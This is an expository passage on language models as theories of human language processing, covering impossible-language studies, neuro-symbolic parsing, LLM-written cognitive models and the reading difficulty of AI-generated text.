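A theory of language should also identify what people could not learn. Katzir's example is a made-up word, "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" would mean that there are more boys than smokers. The verb "outnumber" easily expresses this idea, but no known language has a word like "every" or "most" with this kind of meaning. Rules of syntax also seem to refer to phrases, not word positions. Nobody has found a language that forms negatives by putting "not" after the third word, which would turn "The lamb that the girl fed remained calm" into "The lamb that not the girl fed remained calm". Linguists call languages with such rules impossible languages.

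Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and so can't explain why human languages are the way they are. Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English in various unnatural ways, trained GPT-2 models on each version and measured perplexity on new text throughout training. The models trained on possible languages reached a lower perplexity in fewer steps.

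A smaller experiment in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) supports the same conclusion. GPT-2 small reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural text, compared with 1.63 on a version whose negation rule depends on whether a number is odd or even, and 1.81 on reversed text. But a loss of 0.83 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.3, while GPT-2 had a perplexity of 53 on the Natural Stories texts. The natural text must have been very repetitive or partly memorised by the model, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary English.

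Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell draw the opposite conclusion in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). In their reading of the study by Kallini and colleagues, only two of the impossible languages were clearly harder to learn than English, and the models learned several others almost as easily. They aren't surprised that shuffled text is difficult, because any theory predicts that. Infants learn real languages quickly and from far less input than the models do, which Bowers and Mitchell attribute to inborn expectations that networks lack.

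Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study, reply that this misdescribes their study because every impossible version was harder to learn than English. Both descriptions could be true of a small difference, so the disagreement is partly about how large a difference a theory needs. Tim Hunter raised another problem in 2025, arguing that Kallini and colleagues did not compare their impossible languages with languages whose rules refer to phrases, which is the contrast linguists care about most.

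Studies of more languages have favoured the sceptics. *Anything Goes?* (2025) tested whether language models learn all real languages better than all impossible ones, and found no such separation. Altered English may be harder for a network to learn than English, but no harder than some other real language. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using perplexity, which holds only if perplexity is a good guide to how easily a network learns.

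Futrell and Mahowald think a model can be informative even if it learns impossible languages. They cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. If adults can do this in a laboratory, ease of learning is a poor test of which languages are humanly possible. Futrell and Mahowald prefer to ask which altered languages are hard for a network to learn and why, since the answer may reveal biases that make real languages easy to learn. Engineers can partly control a network's biases, which Kallini and colleagues found varied with how the model splits text into tokens and keeps track of their positions.

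The grammars in reading models do no better on this test. If we reverse the right-hand side of every rule in the small grammar, so that a sentence consists of a verb phrase followed by a noun phrase, the grammar describes English backwards. "Calm remained lamb the fed girl the" then has the same parse as the original sentence, in mirror image, and the same probability. A context-free grammar can also place "not" after the third word, though this is more awkward because the modeller would need separate categories for different positions in the sentence. Linguists who want to exclude reversed English have to add a principle that forbids it, and the explanation would then come from that principle.

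### The same scrutiny for readable models

Readable models face the same objections as neural networks, and some apply to them with more force. For example, if a modeller renamed NP as X17 throughout a grammar, every prediction would stay the same, so the meaning we see in "NP" plays no part in the model. Linguists can defend the common categories, which they did not invent to fit reading times. They treat "the girl" and "the girl fed the lamb" (meaning "the girl who was fed the lamb") as the same type of phrase because both can appear in the same places in a sentence. This defence doesn't work for categories that exist only because of the notation, such as the separate class for "who" and "what" in Ball's model.

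Futrell and Mahowald also defend linguists' categories using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in their heads corresponds to this belief, but attributing it to them still predicts what they will say. A noun phrase could be real in the same sense, as a good summary of what speakers do. This is enough for a grammar that describes a language. But in the retrieval model, a reader stores a noun phrase in memory, its activation decays within seconds and a similar phrase interferes with it, so the phrase has to be something in the reader's head.

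Critics also object that modellers adjust their models' parameters to fit the data. GPT-2 is less open to this objection because its weights come from text, and usually only the delay per bit comes from reading times. Lewis and Vasishth also fitted just one number, but they wrote the rules with the experiments in view. The best defence of their model is that Engelmann and colleagues found no combination of settings that reversed its effects, though this does not apply to the more flexible revised version. But Buxó-Lugo and colleagues point out that some studies calculate surprisal from dozens or hundreds of networks, and picking the best one is also a way of fitting the data.

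Rival grammars often fit the same data, and surprisal can't always distinguish them. The brain recordings have not shown in what order people build phrases either. Modellers can answer this objection if their theories make different predictions for particular words, as Gibson's distance count and the retrieval model did for "sent" and "hoped". Two networks can also make different predictions for a word, but it is then usually unclear which difference between the networks is responsible.

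Modellers choose their test sentences by hand, while language models are tested on ordinary text such as novels. To some extent, choosing sentences is how experiments are supposed to work. Shah and colleagues observe that researchers design some conditions to separate competing theories, and that a model can fit well on average while failing in just those conditions. The practice is harder to defend when the modeller also writes the grammar for the sentences that will test it. Isono can answer this objection because category locality theory also predicts reading times for ordinary stories. Lewis's NL-Soar, with its hundred or so types of structure, does not, and Piantadosi's complaint that minimalist grammars are missing from the shared tests still needs a reply.

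A readable model can also be false. Serre and Pavlick used Ptolemy's astronomy as a warning about networks that predict well, but Ptolemy's system was readable too. An astronomer could name every circle in it, trace a planet's position back to the circles and work out what would happen if one of them were larger. Rawski and Baumont add that the rival sun-centred theory at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately. An astronomer of the time who relied on either readability or fit would have had no reason to abandon Ptolemy's system.

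Serre and Pavlick suggest a better test of a theory, which is whether it carries over to situations it was not fitted to. In their example, networks trained on simulated orbits predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, so they had probably not learned Newton's laws. The retrieval model has faced a test of this kind, because its equations came from research on other kinds of memory. Experiments have mostly confirmed the speed-up it predicts when a plural noun competes at an ungrammatical verb, but not the slowdown it predicts at a grammatical one.

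The model states how a noun's matches with the cues combine, so researchers could question the rule that adds them up and try multiplying them instead. Multiplying them also failed, on the ungrammatical sentences, but researchers could see why. When GPT-2 predicts a slowdown of 7 ms and readers slow down by 202 ms, researchers know the size of the error but not which of the network's 124 million weights are responsible.

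## Can grammars and neural networks be combined without losing interpretability?

Researchers can look for interpretable parts in a trained network or build them in. The recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), introduced in 2016, has them built in, because the network must construct explicit phrases. Later models combine grammars, theories of reading and neural networks in other ways, and they differ in which part can be inspected.

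### Parsing what the network writes

The least intrusive method leaves the network alone and parses its text. Pareschi gives sentences from a language model to a parser for combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word's category shows what it can combine with. Templates then turn the parse into a logical formula. One of his examples is a false sentence, "The Aztec god Zeus loved Europa":

| Words so far | Category | Meaning so far |
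|---|---|---|
| The | NP/N, a noun phrase that lacks a noun | the x that is… |
| The Aztec | NP/N | the x that is Aztec and… |
| The Aztec god | NP | the x that is Aztec and a god |
| The Aztec god Zeus | NP | the x that is Aztec, a god and the same as Zeus |
| The Aztec god Zeus loved Europa | S | that x loved Europa |

By the fourth row, the structure contains the claim that Zeus is Aztec. A program could check this claim against a database of gods and flag the error before reaching the verb. The grammar can't detect the error, because "The Greek god Zeus loved Europa" has the same structure. It only isolates the claim and shows how early in the sentence the claim is complete.

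Pareschi tested the method on 2,922 sentences that four language models wrote in five styles, from news to conversation. The first set of templates produced well-formed formulas for only 40.3 per cent of the sentences, mainly because it mishandled commas, hyphens and possessives. A second set raised this to 97.7 per cent, with little difference between the four models. But a well-formed formula can still be wrong, and Pareschi did not measure how often the parser analysed sentences correctly. The parser also relies on a neural network to choose each word's category, so some of the choices behind the readable structure are hard to trace.

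The parser is a poor model of a reader who interprets each word as it arrives. When Pareschi gave it the beginnings of sentences, it parsed 77 per cent of them as complete sentences. He therefore rearranged the parses of finished sentences to run from left to right. Of 2,814 sentences, 2,790 kept the same formula for their meaning, and the other 24 were malformed in both versions. In the rearranged parses, 67 per cent of relations, such as who loved whom, were complete before the last word, compared with 55 per cent in the originals.

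The method does not reduce the language model's accuracy, because it leaves the model's text unchanged. Pareschi has not yet tested whether the structures help to catch more false claims than a purely neural detector does. The method also does not explain how the network produced the text. If a network wrote "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", the parser could return the right structure without showing whether the network had ever represented the girl as the one being fed. Pareschi makes no claim about that, although McCoy and colleagues have found something like words bound to roles inside other networks.

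### Making a transformer build phrases

In 2022 Laurent Sartran and colleagues introduced transformer grammars, which predict words together with the steps of a parse, as an RNNG does. Once a phrase is complete, the network can no longer attend to its words, only to a single list of numbers that stands for the whole phrase.

In the correct parse of "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", the subject is complete before "remained", so the network must predict "remained" from one list of numbers for all five preceding words. In the wrong parse, it still has "The girl", "fed" and "the lamb" as separate items. We can see which phrases exist and which the network can use at each word, but not what the numbers for a phrase represent.

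Transformer grammars outperformed several strong baselines at predicting the words of single sentences and on tests of syntax. They did worse on whole documents, because the network had to compress each finished sentence into one list of numbers. Sartran and colleagues concluded that models of long texts need some memory that does not depend on phrases. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* found that the spread of a transformer grammar's attention predicted self-paced reading times better than an ordinary transformer's did. Each model explained some differences in reading times that the other did not, so readers may keep track of both words and phrases.

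### An algorithm written as matrices

Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing*, went further and built a whole parsing algorithm into a network. The Cocke–Younger–Kasami algorithm, or CYK, dates from the 1960s. It first labels every single word, then looks for phrases of two words, then three, and so on. To label a longer stretch, it tries every way of splitting the stretch in two and checks whether a rule joins the labels of the two parts. For the girl and the lamb, with the small grammar introduced at the start, it finds:

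| Length | Phrases found |
|---|---|
| 2 words | "The girl" (NP), "the lamb" (NP), "remained calm" (VP) |
| 3 words | "fed the lamb" (VP or PartP) |
| 4 words | "the lamb remained calm" (S) |
| 5 words | "The girl fed the lamb" (S or NP) |
| 6 words | none |
| 7 words | the whole sentence (S) |

The algorithm keeps every possibility, including the sentence "the lamb remained calm", which is not part of the correct parse. It does not model how people read, because it works from short phrases to long ones and finds "remained calm" before it considers "The girl fed the lamb".

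To turn this into a network, Zanzotto and colleagues gave each label and each position in the sentence its own matrix, a square grid of random numbers, together with a second matrix that undoes the first. Multiplying a matrix by its own undoing matrix changes almost nothing, while multiplying it by another one's gives roughly zero. If a minus sign marks the undoing matrices, the rule that joins "The" and "girl" works like this:

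```
"The" is a Det, from 0 to 1        0 · Det · 1
"girl" is an N, from 1 to 2        1 · N · 2
NP → Det N, joined at 1            1⁻ · Det⁻ · NP · N⁻ · 1⁻

(0 · Det · 1) · (1⁻ · Det⁻ · NP · N⁻ · 1⁻) · (1 · N · 2)  ≈  0 · NP · 2
```

Everything between 0 and 2 cancels except NP, so there is a noun phrase from 0 to 2. The network adds up all the labels it has found into one matrix and all the rules into another, so a single round of multiplication tries every rule on every pair of neighbouring phrases. The combinations that should cancel leave some noise, so after each round the network reads out the labels, cleans them and writes them back. Its largest version uses matrices of four million numbers, though the table for a seven-word sentence has only 28 cells.

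Zanzotto and colleagues tested the network on random strings from a very simple artificial grammar. An ordinary CYK program supplied the correct tables. The scores combine how many of a system's labels were right with how many of the correct labels it found, and 1 is perfect:

| System | Strings of 5 to 8 symbols | All test strings |
|---|---|---|
| CYK network, starting with the grammar's rules | 0.806 | 0.775 |
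| CYK network, starting with random rules | 0.412 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 3,000 examples | 0.007 | 0.333 |
| gpt-oss-20B, with a few examples in its prompt | 0.724 | not tested |

The network leads because the researchers wrote the rules into it. When it had to learn the rules, it did worse than the fine-tuned language model on the full test. The language models in the comparison are also small. Any leading model of late 2026 can write the ordinary CYK program, which fills in every table correctly.

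A researcher can decode the network's table after each round, which is not possible with GPT-2, but the network only approximates the original algorithm. Training also adjusts the matrix that holds the rules, so the network may not end up following the rules that a person wrote. The network also does not predict words, so it has no surprisal to compare with reading times.

### When a language model writes the theory

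Researchers can also keep the neural network out of the finished model. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used a language model to write cognitive models as short computer programs. The language model edits a program, the computer scores how well the new version predicts behaviour, and the language model then edits the better versions further. The data came from three species choosing between options that brought rewards. In each species, the programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had made by hand.

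These early programs still predicted less accurately than neural networks. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) closed most of that gap by using a stronger search on five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. On average, the best programs predicted choices about as well as the recurrent networks. In the human task, where people repeatedly chose among four options, the programs were 0.9 percentage points behind the networks and 5.8 points ahead of the hand-made model.

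The best-fitting programs were hard to read, however. By a standard estimate of the effort a programmer needs to understand a piece of code, they were 12.7 times as demanding as the hand-made models. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search for simpler programs, with a minimum fit that no program could fall below, and repeated it with three different minimums:

| Program | Effort to understand, relative to the best-fitting program | How well the researchers could follow it |
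|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 100% | too long and repetitive to interpret easily |
| Simplified, high minimum fit | 30% | often not completely |
| Simplified, medium minimum fit | 14% | completely, with moderate effort |
| Simplified, low minimum fit | 10% | easily |

Simpler programs fit the data less well. Yet the simplest were easier to understand than the hand-made models, and 54 of the 58 programs the researchers compared still predicted choices significantly better than those models. We can see directly how much fit is lost as the programs become more readable, because they all perform the same task on the same data.

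Even a readable program can mislead. In the human task, the programs at first seemed to adjust an option's value gradually after each reward, as textbook theories assume. When the researchers automatically simplified that step, they found that the program could replace the old value with the latest reward. The names in a program don't guarantee that it works as they suggest, because the language model borrows terms like "learning rate" from the scientific literature. The programs still make testable predictions, though. Two programs predicted that after a long run of one choice, a single different choice would eliminate the tendency to return to the repeated one, and the data confirmed this.

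Other groups have added safeguards. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, found that automatic searches often favour fit over plausibility. Their system rejects models with an invalid structure and removes redundant parameters. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that also designs experiments to distinguish between rival programs and runs the experiments on people. It found a new regularity in how people make decisions, which the researchers confirmed in a further experiment. The programs are still hypotheses, as *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) stresses about programs that describe how people and language models play a repeated game.

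Nobody appears to have used this method on sentence comprehension. It would be harder there because a program would also need a lexicon and a grammar, whereas a program that predicts choices needs only the earlier choices and rewards and a few numbers in memory. A search for programs that fit reading data from ordinary text might find ones that use only word length, frequency and common word pairs, which already predict such data well. Researchers could instead search for programs that fit the garden-path data of Huang and colleagues, holding back one of the three constructions as a test. The search could start from the processing tree of Paape and colleagues and look for a rule that derives the time a repair takes from the change in structure.

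### Measuring the difficulty of AI-written text

Theories of reading can also serve to examine what AI systems write. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier research has linked to slow reading. Most of them save words:

| Feature | Example | Longer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | the lamb the girl fed | the lamb that was fed by the girl |
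| Verb made from a noun | calendar it | put it on the calendar |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | this asymmetry bites | this asymmetry causes problems |
| Three or more stacked nouns | horror movie soundtrack | soundtrack for a horror movie |

They also measured how far apart related words are, which matters in Gibson's theory, and how often a text contains word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection.

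The texts came from 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and several small open models. Twelve of them held 120 conversations with a simulated user, nine worked through 45 programming sessions, and all 14 wrote 980 essays in total on topics set for American school students. For comparison, Clark and colleagues used film subtitles, a question-and-answer website for programmers, and 2,934 highly rated student essays. They also used another program to translate each AI-written sentence into Japanese and back. If a feature became rarer after this, the model had probably chosen it over another way of saying the same thing.

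The nine most capable models used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word sequences than the human writers. Most of them also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relatives without "that" in conversation. The translated versions usually contained fewer of the difficult features, especially in conversations and programming sessions. Translation tends to replace unusual wording regardless of who wrote it, but that can't fully explain this, because the texts of the small Llama models changed much less.

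The comparison with people is weakest for the strongest results, those on inanimate subjects and rare word sequences, because it rests on the essays alone, and students in grades 6 to 12 wrote the human essays. Adult professionals might also use rarer combinations of words than schoolchildren do. The counts also don't directly measure difficulty. Some object relatives, such as "the job you hate", are common and probably easy to read, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that frequency reduces the difficulty of the construction.

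They attribute this to developers increasingly rewarding models for correct solutions in mathematics and programming, but not for being easy to follow. In the Olmo family of open models, the signs of compression grew from the base model to the version trained on instructions, and again to the version trained to reason. The trend can reverse, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

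### What a length penalty does to grammar

Clark and colleagues tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that they trained to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. They rewarded correct sentences and subtracted a penalty for every token. In some runs, a second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. For two equally correct sentences, the best strategy under both penalties is:

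```
ln(short / long) after  =  ln(short / long) before  +  λ × Δ / β
```

Here "short / long" is the probability of the shorter sentence divided by that of the longer one, λ is the penalty per token, Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β is the strength of the second penalty. With the largest λ in the experiment, 0.1, and a β of 0.04, saving one token adds 2.5 to the logarithm, which raises the odds of the shorter version about twelvefold. A model that used to leave out "that" half the time would then do so 92 per cent of the time. Without the second penalty, the shift continues until training ends. In those runs, the model left out "that" more than 98 per cent of the time where it could, however small the length penalty was.

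One of the optional words was the "that" in "knew that the answer was wrong". Leaving it out creates the same temporary ambiguity as in "The girl found the lamb remained calm", the mildest of the three garden paths. The model also began to drop "that" in phrases it had not practised, such as "sure that the door was locked". Of four unrelated choices, only the one between "the roof of the house" and "the house's roof" shifted, and only without the second penalty. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce such habits in a small model, but not that it did so in the commercial models.

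### Is the text slower to read?

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, estimated reading times for AI-written text. They trained a neural network, RoBERTa, on eye-tracking data to predict how long people look at each word, and compared it with simpler methods. The most interpretable of these was a weighted sum of 15 named features, such as word length, frequency and GPT-2 surprisal. On passages from a corpus not used to fit any of the methods, the network's estimate of the average time per word was off by 16.1 ms, and the weighted sum's by 21.1 ms.

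Cekini and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without changing the facts and applied the network to both versions:

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words per article | 511 | 496 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted time per article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which raises the predicted time per word, but their average surprisal, calculated with a small neural language model, was 6.5 per cent lower. Surprisal alone therefore predicts that the rewrites are easier to read, whereas the word counts of Clark and colleagues suggest that AI-written text is harder. Both could be true if AI-written text uses unusual words in predictable places. Surprisal may also be misleading for this kind of text, because one language model's writing could be more predictable to another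 model than to a person.

The predicted difference of 3.5 ms per word is much smaller than the network's typical error on a single text, though these errors may partly cancel out over 496 pairs. Neither study timed anyone reading AI-written text. The paired articles would suit such an experiment, because each pair covers the same facts and the two measures predict opposite results for reading time per word.
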